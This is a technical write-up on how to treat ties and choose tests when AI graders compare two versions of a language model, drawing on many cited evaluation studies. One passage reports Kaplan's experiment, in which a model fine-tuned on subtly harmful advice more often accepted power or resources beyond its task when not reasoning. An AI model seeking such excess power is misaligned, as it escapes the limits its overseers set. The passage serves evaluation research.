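A developer can apply the test to a five-level rubric by choosing a pass mark. Suppose that in the 200-prompt example, 18 changes cross the mark upwards and 7 downwards. The exact p-value is 0.043 and the approximation gives 0.046. The pass rate rises by 11/200, or 5.5 points. But the pass mark turns another 25 score changes into ties because they don't cross it, and a different mark would keep a different set of changes. The developer therefore needs to choose the mark before seeing the scores, and needs a reason to care about that boundary more than the others.

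Soumik used McNemar's test to compare ways of instructing AI graders, and handled two kinds of tie. The first was a grader's verdict that two answers were tied, which Soumik counted as correct only if the human label was also a tie. Soumik rejected half credit for these verdicts because it would inflate agreement and because systems that use a grader need a definite verdict. The second kind arose when both sets of instructions gave the right verdict on a prompt, or both gave the wrong one. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 400 pairs of answers in both orders, it corrected 31 of its original verdicts and changed 12 from right to wrong. That gives χ² = 18²/43 = 7.53 and a p-value of 0.006, with 89% of the prompts tied.

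Soumik estimates that the test needs 40 to 50 discordant pairs on 400 prompts for 80% power, which corresponds to a gain of 4 to 5 points. Additional discordant pairs also add noise, so this range is not a general requirement. The smallest detectable surplus of gains over losses is about 2.8 × √(u + d), where u + d is the number of discordant pairs. With 50 discordant pairs, the surplus is 20 prompts, or 5 points. One of Soumik's GPT-4o comparisons had 81 discordant pairs, which raises the detectable gain to 6.3 points.

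### The mean difference

The sign-flip test can use the sum of the actual differences instead of the sum of their signed ranks. Ties contribute zero to every sum, so removing them does not change the result. In the example, the sum is 18 levels and the exact p-value is 0.056.

The normal curve gave 0.044 for the same sum, because it leaves out about half of the probability of a sum of exactly 18.

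The exact p-value from the sign-flip test requires exchangeability. In large samples, the test also keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level if the versions only have equal average scores, because the variance across sign flips then matches the true variance of the summed differences. With 20 gains of four levels and 80 losses of one, the sum is zero and the p-value is 1, whereas the signed-rank test was strongly significant.

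A bootstrap adds a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference. The analyst draws 200 differences with replacement from the original 200, ties included, and calculates their mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Here it is close to the interval from the normal approximation, which runs from 0.003 to 0.177 levels. The interval just excludes zero, but the exact p-value is just above 0.05, so neither result deserves much weight as a yes-or-no verdict.

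The bootstrap becomes unreliable when very few pairs differ. Suppose the new version gains one level on four prompts and ties on the other 496. The data contain no losses, so no resample can contain one. A resample consists entirely of ties with probability (496/500)⁵⁰⁰, or 1.8%. Since this is below 2.5%, the 95% interval starts above zero and the improvement looks significant, although the exact p-value is 0.125.

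### The net share improved

The net share is (u − d)/n, where n includes the ties. It gives every gain the same value, whatever its size. If the prompts are independent, its standard error is:

Standard error = √(u + d − (u − d)²/n)/n

In the example, the standard error is √49.5/200 = 3.5 points, so the 95% interval around the net share of 5 points runs from −1.9 to 11.9. When very few scores change, this formula has the same weakness as the bootstrap, so an exact interval is safer.

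Counting a tie as half a win gives the same result as testing the net share, provided the analyst calculates the standard error from the scores themselves rather than from the formula for 200 coin tosses. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, give a system 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and test whether its average differs from 0.5. For the 200 prompts, the average would be 105/200 = 0.525, with a standard error of 0.0176. The distance from 0.5 and the standard error are both half their values for the net share, so z is 1.42 either way.

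Describing many of these ties as half-wins is still questionable. Five AI graders judged each of Han and Kim's 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders, and the study recorded a tie when a grader's two verdicts did not pick the same winner. Tie rates ranged from 11.6% to 22.1%. Comparing these rates with the reported rates of consistent verdicts shows that, for every grader, more than nine in ten of the ties came from a verdict that changed with the order.

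### Ordered-logit models

An ordered-logit model treats each score as a continuous quantity that cutpoints divide into levels. It needs the original scores, not just the differences. For a comparison of two versions, the model is:

logit P(score ≤ k) = cₖ − aₚ − βv

The logit of a probability x is ln(x/(1 − x)). The cutpoint cₖ separates level k from the level above, aₚ is the effect of prompt p (higher for easier prompts), and v is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The analyst estimates β, the new version's advantage. If β is 0.4, the new version's odds of scoring above any given level are about 1.5 (e⁰·⁴) times the old version's odds on the same prompt.

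The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the levels need not be equally spaced. It assumes that β is the same at every cutpoint. This assumption fails if one version earns both more top scores and more bottom scores than the other, and a single β would then not show the rise in failures.

Ties need no special rule. Two scores of 5 on the same prompt suggest an easy prompt, so they mainly affect the estimate of aₚ and have little effect on that of β. However, if the analyst estimates a separate prompt effect aₚ for every prompt, the estimate of β is too large. With pass/fail scores and one answer from each version, it is exactly twice what it should be. In the McNemar example, the correct odds ratio is 18/7, or 2.6, but separate prompt effects would give (18/7)², or 6.6. Analysts usually avoid this by assuming that the prompt effects come from one normal distribution and estimating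 its spread.

Several recent studies of AI graders use models of this family. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute give an ordered-logit model that can compare language models and check the grader for bias in one analysis, with optional effects for each prompt and each grader. They demonstrate it on simulated scores and don't test how well it fits real ones. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends a related model that subtracts prompt difficulty and grader severity from a language model's ability. The adjustment for severity matters if different graders scored the two versions.

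*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses ordered thresholds to study the graders themselves. Each threshold is the quality at which a grader starts to give a particular score or higher. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits an ordered-logit model to human ratings, with the AI grader's underlying score as an input.

A more complex analysis does not always change the conclusion. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared ratings of simulated counselling sessions on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Its ordinal models supported the direction of the results from the ordinary scores.

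An analyst can also fit the model to the paired differences. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) did this with people's ratings of answers from three language models and from human therapists. The differences ranged from −4 to 4, so a tie was the middle of nine categories. The study's model included an effect for each participant because ratings from the same person are related.

When comparing two versions of one AI model, the cutpoints have to be symmetric around zero. Otherwise, the statistical model could fit an excess of gains by shifting the cutpoints instead of the advantage. With symmetric cutpoints, the estimated advantage from the 200 prompts is about 0.25 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.16.

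This version of the model is close to Pratt's method. The score test for "no advantage" uses the slope of the log-likelihood at zero and weights a category that covers cumulative shares from A to B by A + B − 1. Under the null hypothesis, the one-level gains cover 0.875 to 0.975 and the two-level gains cover 0.975 to 1. Their weights are therefore 0.85 and 0.975, a ratio of 1.15, and the p-value is 0.125. The ratio and the p-value both match those from Pratt's method. Pratt's rule therefore suits a developer who thinks of a tie as a small difference in the middle of a continuous scale.

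### A Bayesian test with a region of practical equality

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that researchers should stop using significance tests to compare machine-learning methods. One co-author, Demšar, had recommended the signed-rank test in a 2006 paper. One of their objections is that enough data will make a trivial difference significant. In one example, the p-value for two classifiers fell from 0.077 with 15 accuracy measurements to 0.048 with 100, although nearly all the differences were smaller than one percentage point.

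Their Bayesian signed-rank test starts with a region that the analyst considers practically equal, such as differences of less than 1%. It then works as follows:

1. Add one artificial difference of zero, with a small weight, as the prior.
2. Give all the differences random weights that add up to 1.
3. Pick two differences at random according to these weights, and find the probability that their average favours the new version, favours the old one or falls in the region.
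4. Repeat with new weights, and report how often each of the three outcomes is the most probable.

The test assumes independent prompts and keeps every tie. With equal weights and a region of practical equality narrower than half a level, the 200 prompts give probabilities of 58% for practical equality, 26% for the new version being better and 16% for the old one being better. Practical equality remains the most probable outcome under almost any random weights, so the posterior probability that it is the most probable outcome is close to 1.

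A high tie rate is almost enough to produce that result. If a share t of prompts tie, two prompts chosen at random both tie with probability t², which is more than half once t exceeds 0.71. The test would then favour practical equality even if every change in score were a serious failure.

### Are ties evidence?

*TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), states that zero differences "must be excluded from the analysis". The opposing view is that dropping ties discards evidence that the versions are alike. Both views are correct, but they concern different quantities.

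Let t be the probability of a tie, and g the probability that a change is a gain. With z ties, u gains and d losses, the probability of the data is proportional to:

tᶻ(1 − t)ᵘ⁺ᵈ × gᵘ(1 − g)ᵈ

The ties appear only in the first part and g only in the second, so the number of ties does not affect the evidence about g, or about which version wins when the scores differ. But the net share improved depends on both parts, since it equals (1 − t)(2g − 1). Because 2g − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the net share cannot exceed the share of prompts that changed, in either direction. If 95% of prompts tie, the net change is at most 5 percentage points either way.

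The separation fails if t and g are linked. Suppose a new version is better by the same amount on every prompt, and the grader rounds small differences to zero. A larger improvement then produces fewer ties, so a high tie rate is evidence that the improvement is small. But the tie rate cannot show whether the new version is better or worse, because an equally large decline would produce just as many ties.

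Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a draw is evidence of equal ability, using data from sites where people compare two chatbots' answers. The rating systems on these sites, like those in chess, treat it as such evidence and move the two ratings closer together after a draw. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. When Tang and colleagues stopped updating the ratings after draws, the ratings predicted later outcomes slightly better, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. Those later outcomes still included draws.

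Draws depended more on the question than on the gap between the models' ratings. They were 37% more likely than usual for very easy questions and 35% more likely for highly objective ones, according to difficulty and subjectivity labels from GPT-4.1. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely. This supports leaving ties out when judging which model is better. However, the study compared different models, and two releases of one model behave much more alike.

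### What ties can support

A non-significant result does not show that two versions are equal. *Exploring the possibilities and limitations of customized large language model* compared two doctors' ratings of an AI system for cervical cancer screening. The signed-rank test gave p-values of 0.059 for accuracy, 0.063 for clarity and 0.317 for usefulness, and the study concluded that the ratings were "essentially equivalent". The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.317 when only one pair differs. If only one pair differed on usefulness, the test could not have found a significant difference, and the large number of ties would have been much better evidence of agreement.

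An equivalence test uses that evidence. The analyst chooses a margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The analyst rejects it by showing, with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, that the difference is above the negative margin and below the positive one. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

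The table keeps the 30 gains and 20 losses and adds ties:

| Prompts | Tie rate | Sign test p-value | Net share | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 0.20 | 5 points | −0.8 to 10.8 | No |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.20 | 1 point | −0.2 to 2.2 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 0.20 | 0.1 points | −0.02 to 0.22 | Yes |

The sign test cannot tell these three cases apart. The equivalence test can, because the ties show that changes are rare.

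If every prompt ties, the signed-rank test has nothing to rank, and a bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0, which is far too narrow. The ties can still bound the share of prompts whose scores change. If 1% of prompts changed score, the chance of seeing no change in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A developer who sees 300 ties can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar prompts change score.

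A developer can also make equivalence easier to show by adding easy prompts, just as adding them weakened the result under Pratt's method. The conclusion applies only to the mix of prompts tested, so the mix has to resemble the intended use.

Whether two graders count as equally accurate depends on the chosen margin as well as the data. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a classifier-like grader with three language models on nine sets of human ratings, and called two graders equal in accuracy if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. Eight of the 27 comparisons met this standard, and 21 would have met it with a margin of 7.5 points. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they chose the margin after the fact, and they report the smallest margin that each comparison would support. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language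 Models*, reports the same kind of figure for versions of a single model, so readers can apply their own margin.

Kaplan also found a case where equivalence in one setting was badly misleading. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. He measured how often each version turned down offers of more power or resources than its task needed. When the models reasoned before answering, the rates differed by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4, well within a 5-point margin. With reasoning switched off, the harmfully trained version did 30 points worse.

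### Several answers or gradings per prompt

All these analyses assume that the pairs are independent. If each version answers every prompt five times, 200 prompts produce 1,000 pairs, but the five pairs from one prompt tend to be similar. Grading the same answers again adds even less new information.

In an extreme case, only two prompts change, both for the better, and a perfectly consistent grader scores each pair of answers five times. Counting each score separately puts ten gains and no losses in the table, for a p-value of 0.002. The repeated scores add no evidence, so the correct count is two gains, for a p-value of 0.5.

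In general, if k differences from the same prompt have correlation ρ, treating them as independent makes the variance of the mean too small by this factor:

Factor = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

With five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the standard error is too small by a factor of √3. A test at the 5% level would then give false alarms about 26% of the time. Chandrahas, citing earlier work, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones researchers usually report. According to Kaplan, Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half as large as it should be, a 95% interval misses the true value about a third of the time.

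Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a widely cited guide, recommends standard errors that allow for related questions, and paired differences at the level of the question. There are three common ways to group the data:

- **Average first.** Calculate each version's mean score on a prompt, subtract, and use one difference per prompt. Any of the tests can follow. A sign flip then reverses the whole prompt at once.
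- **Resample whole prompts.** In the bootstrap, draw prompts instead of pairs, and keep all the answers of each prompt together.
- **Model the prompt.** Include a prompt effect, as in the ordered-logit model. If the new version helps on some prompts and hurts on others, the advantage β also has to vary by prompt, or the interval will still be too narrow.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* ran six models three times on each of 50 patient scenarios and used the 50 scenarios, not the 150 answers per model, as the units for its signed-rank tests. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and likewise resampled whole questions.

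Grouping related ratings before testing them can change the conclusion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders, Jev and Gemini, rate 75 turns of dialogue on eight criteria each. Only Jev was right on 37 of the 600 ratings and only Gemini on 59, which gave a p-value of 0.032. But ratings of the same turn are related, so they also counted which grader did better on each turn. Jev led on 17 turns, Gemini led on 25 and 33 were tied. The exact sign test, which leaves out ties, gave a p-value of 0.28. The 33 ties did not show that the graders' accuracy was within 5 points either, because the 90% bound on the difference was 7.2 points.

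Sometimes a group contains more than one prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch resampled the prompts, questions or contexts that their items shared, nine of twelve intervals widened and four conclusions changed. Prompts that a developer writes from one template also need to be resampled as a group.

Averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt reduces the noise within prompts but not the variation between them. Kaplan found that the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, so grading the same answers again would have added little precision. Halving the smallest detectable difference would have required four times as many questions.

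Any developer can also copy a check from Kaplan's design. Each model answered every question twice, and he compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. On the questions about power and resources, 2 of 40 did. If much more than 5% of the intervals exclude zero when a model is compared with itself, the developer has probably counted related pairs as independent.

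## Can the grader be changed so that fewer pairs tie?

Finer scales, expected scores, repeated gradings, sums of yes/no criteria and direct comparison can all reduce ties. They make a comparison more sensitive only if the new differences reflect the quality of the answers. A lower tie rate isn't evidence that they do, because adding random numbers to the scores can also remove every tie.

### Why random noise does not help

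Adding a tiny random number to every score in the 200-prompt example breaks all the ties but has nearly the same effect as tossing a coin for the sign of each zero. The 150 former zeros get ranks 1 to 150 with random signs, which add noise to T but no evidence. The average z is 1.16, compared with 2.09 when the analyst drops the zeros.

Accuracy on pairs that used to tie is a better check of the new method than the tie rate. A method that adds only noise will pick the better answer in about half of those pairs.

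If the finer grader gives only weak information about the former ties, z may still fall. To keep z at 2.09 in the example, the 150 former ties would have to split about 85 to 65 in favour of the new version. Suppose the new version really is better on 60% of those prompts, and the finer grader picks the better answer 72% of the time. It would record about 82 gains and 68 losses, and z would fall to about 1.8. z would fall less if the grader were more reliable on larger differences, which get higher ranks.

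### Finer scales

A grader given more levels may not use them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, used 2,985 prompts from RewardBench, each with one answer labelled as better. When GPT-4o gave its most probable score, moving from 9 levels to 99 raised its tie rate from 17% to 20%. Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy, counting a tie as half right, stayed at 72%, so breaking those ties at random would have done as well on average.

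Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that models' scores were closer to human ratings on finer scales. Ten models rated about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity, and their scores were compared with average human ratings from 1 to 7. The average error was 0.44 points on scales of 0 to 1 (with decimals) and 0 to 100, and 0.55 points on whole-number scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3. Rounding may explain much of this gap, because the human averages were fractions and even a perfect grader limited to whole numbers would be off by about 0.25 points on average.

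Graders that used the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they read zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. Changing only the scale moved a grader's average error by up to 0.93 points, so a developer can't compare scores for two model versions graded on different scales.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales with different ranges and allowed fractions on all of them. Six models and twelve people scored 150 items, and the two groups agreed best on a scale of 0 to 5. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.853 on that scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. This seems to contradict the conclusion above, but because fractions were allowed, the study did not test how many levels a grader should have.

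Finer scales also make graders agree less often, even when scores are grouped more broadly. When *PersistBench* compared scale lengths, agreement on these broader groups fell from 70% with five levels to 47% with eight.

### Expected scores

An AI grader assigns a probability to each score it could give. Usually the analyst sees only one score, but some models also report the probabilities. The expected score uses all of them:

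Expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

For example, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this method to grade answers from 0 to 100 on how well they respect human values. If the grader assigns 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, the score is 34.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) proposed this idea in *G-Eval*. They noticed that models mostly gave whole numbers even when asked for decimals, which caused many ties, and that one score often dominated. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so they estimated these probabilities by grading each answer 20 times.

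In Liu and colleagues' test on summaries that people had rated, expected scores raised GPT-4's Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. They attribute the fall to how tau treats ties. Tau counts pairs of answers that the grader and people put in the same or the opposite order, and tied pairs count as neither. A grader can therefore improve its tau by giving equal scores to answers it would otherwise put in the wrong order.

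Later tests give clearer evidence that expected scores add information. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when two answers tied on GPT-4o's most probable score with nine levels, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time. Switching to the expected score raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from the tied pairs, which were 17% of the total. Raising accuracy on them from the 50% expected of a coin toss to 72% adds 3.7 points.

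Expected scores also make a finer scale more useful. Rounding GPT-4o's expected score to the nearest level left 16% of pairs tied with nine levels but only 3% with 99. The unrounded score was right on just 53% of the pairs that tied with 99 levels, so those ties held little remaining information. However, the 99-level scale made GPT-4o slightly less accurate overall, at 86.7% with unrounded expected scores.

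*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined expected scores with a 100-point scale and counted how often a grader's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons. For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% with ordinary five-level scores to 14.9%, though a method like G-Eval's already lowered them to 15.8%. This measure partly rewards any tie-breaking, because it counts a conflict whenever two scores tie but the direct comparison has a winner. Even random tie-breaking would remove about half of those conflicts. Agreement with human-checked scores improved less. The new method was closer to them than the ordinary scores were in 52% of cases on a five-point scale and 55% on a 100-point scale.

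The method works less well if the grader reasons before it gives a score, because the reasoning often determines the score and leaves one level with nearly all the probability. With nine levels, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single answer was about 0.8 levels without reasoning and 0.3 with it. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT assigned a probability of 99.7% to a score of 3 and almost all of the rest to a score of 2, so the expected score was 2.997.

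*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* therefore uses the reported probabilities only when the grader answers without reasoning. For a grader that reasons, it repeats the grading several times and counts how often each score occurs.

Expected scores also create a problem for the signed-rank test. If two answers score 2.997 and 2.999, the difference barely affects a t-test, but the signed-rank test gives it a rank and counts it as a full gain or loss. With 150 such pairs, ranks 1 to 150 would go to differences too small to matter.

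The analyst can prevent this by treating differences below a threshold as ties. *TrustJudge* recommends a small threshold. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) chooses the threshold that makes the grader tie about as often as people do. That is reasonable if people judged similar pairs, but matching how often they tied doesn't ensure that the right pairs tie.

### Grading the same answer several times

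Averaging m gradings on a K-level scale allows m(K − 1) + 1 different scores, so five gradings on a five-level scale allow 21. Whether the extra scores help depends on why the gradings vary.

Suppose a grader gives each of two equally good answers a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2. The answers tie 68% of the time if each is graded once, and 32% of the time if each score is the average of five gradings. Because the answers are equally good, this reduction in ties comes entirely from noise. Now suppose the new answer is better and gets a 5 with probability 0.4, while the old answer still gets a 5 with probability 0.2. Averaging five gradings then lowers the tie rate from 56% to 21% and adds real information, because the share of non-tied pairs that favour the better answer rises from 73% to 82%.

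A deterministic grader gives the same score every time, so averaging its repeated scores still gives only five possible values. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000. One of the models retested at temperature 0 was deterministic. Among the retested models, 38% to 100% of the variation between gradings came from the temperature setting of 0.7.

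Repeated grading makes scores more stable, but it cannot remove a grader's consistent errors. A grader's general harshness mostly cancels out in a paired comparison. In Sunkavalli's data, the remaining variance is 3,471 from each grader's particular reaction to each essay and 1,877 from variation between gradings. Averaging five gradings reduces the second part to 375, which lowers the total by 28%, while unlimited gradings would lower it by only 35%.

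The benefit is larger when single gradings are unreliable. *Rating Roulette* (2025) graded answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, three times each. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. If alpha is treated as the reliability r of a single grading, the standard formula for the reliability of an average is:

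Reliability of m gradings = mr/(1 + (m − 1)r)

DeepSeek-R1 would need four gradings per answer to reach the usual target of 0.8, and Llama 3.1 would need twelve. Reaching that target would still not show whether the scores were right. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which averages three gradings on a scale from 0 to 100, checks repeatability and agreement with people separately.

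Averaging over different graders can also cancel some of their individual errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. With either kind of averaging, each prompt still contributes only one pair to the test, however many gradings are averaged.

### Adding up yes/no criteria

Twenty yes/no criteria of equal weight also give 21 possible scores. If the two versions differ on each criterion with probability 10%, equally often in either direction and independently of the other criteria, any one criterion ties on 90% of prompts, but the totals tie on only 30%. That 30% consists of 12% where no criterion differs and 18% where gains and losses cancel.

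Unequal weights would break most of those cancellations. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, a 2026 shared-task report, describes a team that scored about twenty criteria separately, applied the rubric's weights and got totals without ties. The team considered ties a major source of error for graders that give one overall score. Whether such totals are more informative depends on the weights, because a version that gains one criterion and loses another now wins if the gained criterion has the larger weight and loses if it has the smaller.

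Criteria add little if the grader scores them all from one overall impression. In the extreme case, every answer passes all twenty or none, and the sum is a pass/fail score. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the correlation between sub-scores that essay quality did not explain. Among six cheaper graders, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they scored each criterion in a separate call.

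Another team in the shared task found that changing the order of the criteria affected scores far more than repeating the grading did, so the team averaged scores from the original and reversed orders.

Adding up the criteria an answer passes is also less sensitive to inconsistent grading than requiring it to pass all of them. If each of twenty verdicts independently has a 98% chance of being the same in a second grading, all twenty will match only 67% of the time. A single changed verdict moves the sum by one point but can reverse an all-or-nothing decision. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, uses all-or-nothing decisions and checks for such reversals by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times.

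### Showing the grader both answers

Having the grader compare two answers directly can add a lot of information, as Landesberg found for pairs that had tied on separate scores. This suits some graders better than others. On RewardBench, without reasoning, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when it compared answers directly and 88.0% when it scored them separately, using the probabilities in both cases. Llama-3.1-8B did better when it scored answers separately.

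The grader may favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose it picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the developer always shows the new version first. On 200 prompts where the two answers are equally good, the new version is expected to win 120 to 80, which gives a p-value of 0.005. The fixed order breaks exchangeability, so the developer has to randomise the order or grade every pair in both orders.

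Recording a tie when the verdicts from the two orders disagree can waste information. Wang, Zhang and Choi got 57% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B by taking a verdict from each order and then combining the verdicts. They got 73% by adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. The grader was often more confident in one order than in the other, and its confidence helped to identify the better answer.

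With three or more versions, direct comparisons can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* found contradictions in 24% of sets of five answers when GPT-4o compared the answers in both orders, and in 6% when the researchers combined its probabilities. Some of these may not be errors, because the study counts a contradiction when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. This can happen when two differences too small for the grader to detect add up to one it can detect.

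A choice between A and B doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is, so the analysis becomes a sign test. It also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, since the better of two dangerous answers is still chosen.

### What the changes cost

The table shows the number of grading calls for two versions on 200 prompts:

| Method | Possible scores per answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|
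| One score from 1 to 5 | 5 | 400 |
| One score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 400 |
| Expected score from reported probabilities | Almost continuous | 400 |
| Average of five gradings from 1 to 5 | 21 | 2,000 |
| Twenty yes/no criteria, one call each | 21 | 8,000 |
| Direct comparison in both orders | None | 400 |

Direct comparison requires many more calls as the number of versions grows. Scoring ten versions separately takes ten calls per prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

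Scores can also lose their fixed meaning. A rubric can define a 2, but the difference between a 63 and a 64 is harder to define. A total of 14 out of 20 may hide a failure on the only safety criterion.

### When a coarse scale is still right

A coarse scale is the better choice if a level triggers a decision, for example if any answer scored 1 must go to a human reviewer. An average can hide such an answer. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, but only the first set includes an answer that needs review.

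Finer levels also help little if nobody can check whether the grader applies them correctly. *PersistBench* kept three levels for helpful use of memory because finer distinctions were hard to validate without better human labels.

A fine scale also doesn't guarantee accurate decisions at a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays in Sunkavalli's study passed on the human scores but failed on one harsh grader's scores. After an adjustment based on 100 essays with human scores, the grader still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the mark.

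If the grader reports a probability for each level, one call gives both a level and an expected score. A developer can then use the levels to count severe failures and the expected scores to compare the versions.

### Why the scale and the test must be fixed first

A developer who tries three scales and two rules for zeros has six p-values to choose from. If the versions were exchangeable and the six results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.05 or less would be up to 26%. The actual chance would be lower because the results come from the same answers, but reporting only the smallest p-value would still usually produce false alarms more than 5% of the time. Choosing a tie threshold after seeing the scores creates the same problem.

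The developer can instead choose the method on a separate set of prompts, using answers from older versions. Pairs that people have already ranked can be used to check whether the method adds information. The developer can also compare two sets of answers from the same version to see how often the method finds differences that are only noise.

Keeping the method fixed means using the same grader for both versions. Sunkavalli found that scores fell by an average of 133 points out of 1,000 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. A developer who compared new scores with stored ones from the older grader could mistake that drop for a decline in the model under test.

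Sunkavalli's study also shows how precise such a plan has to be. It set its hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, including a test of whether AI graders were as accurate as a second trained person. The best AI grader met that standard on one of four essay sets, but the plan did not specify how many sets were required. Sunkavalli reported the result under both readings of the plan and chose the stricter one, under which the hypothesis failed.
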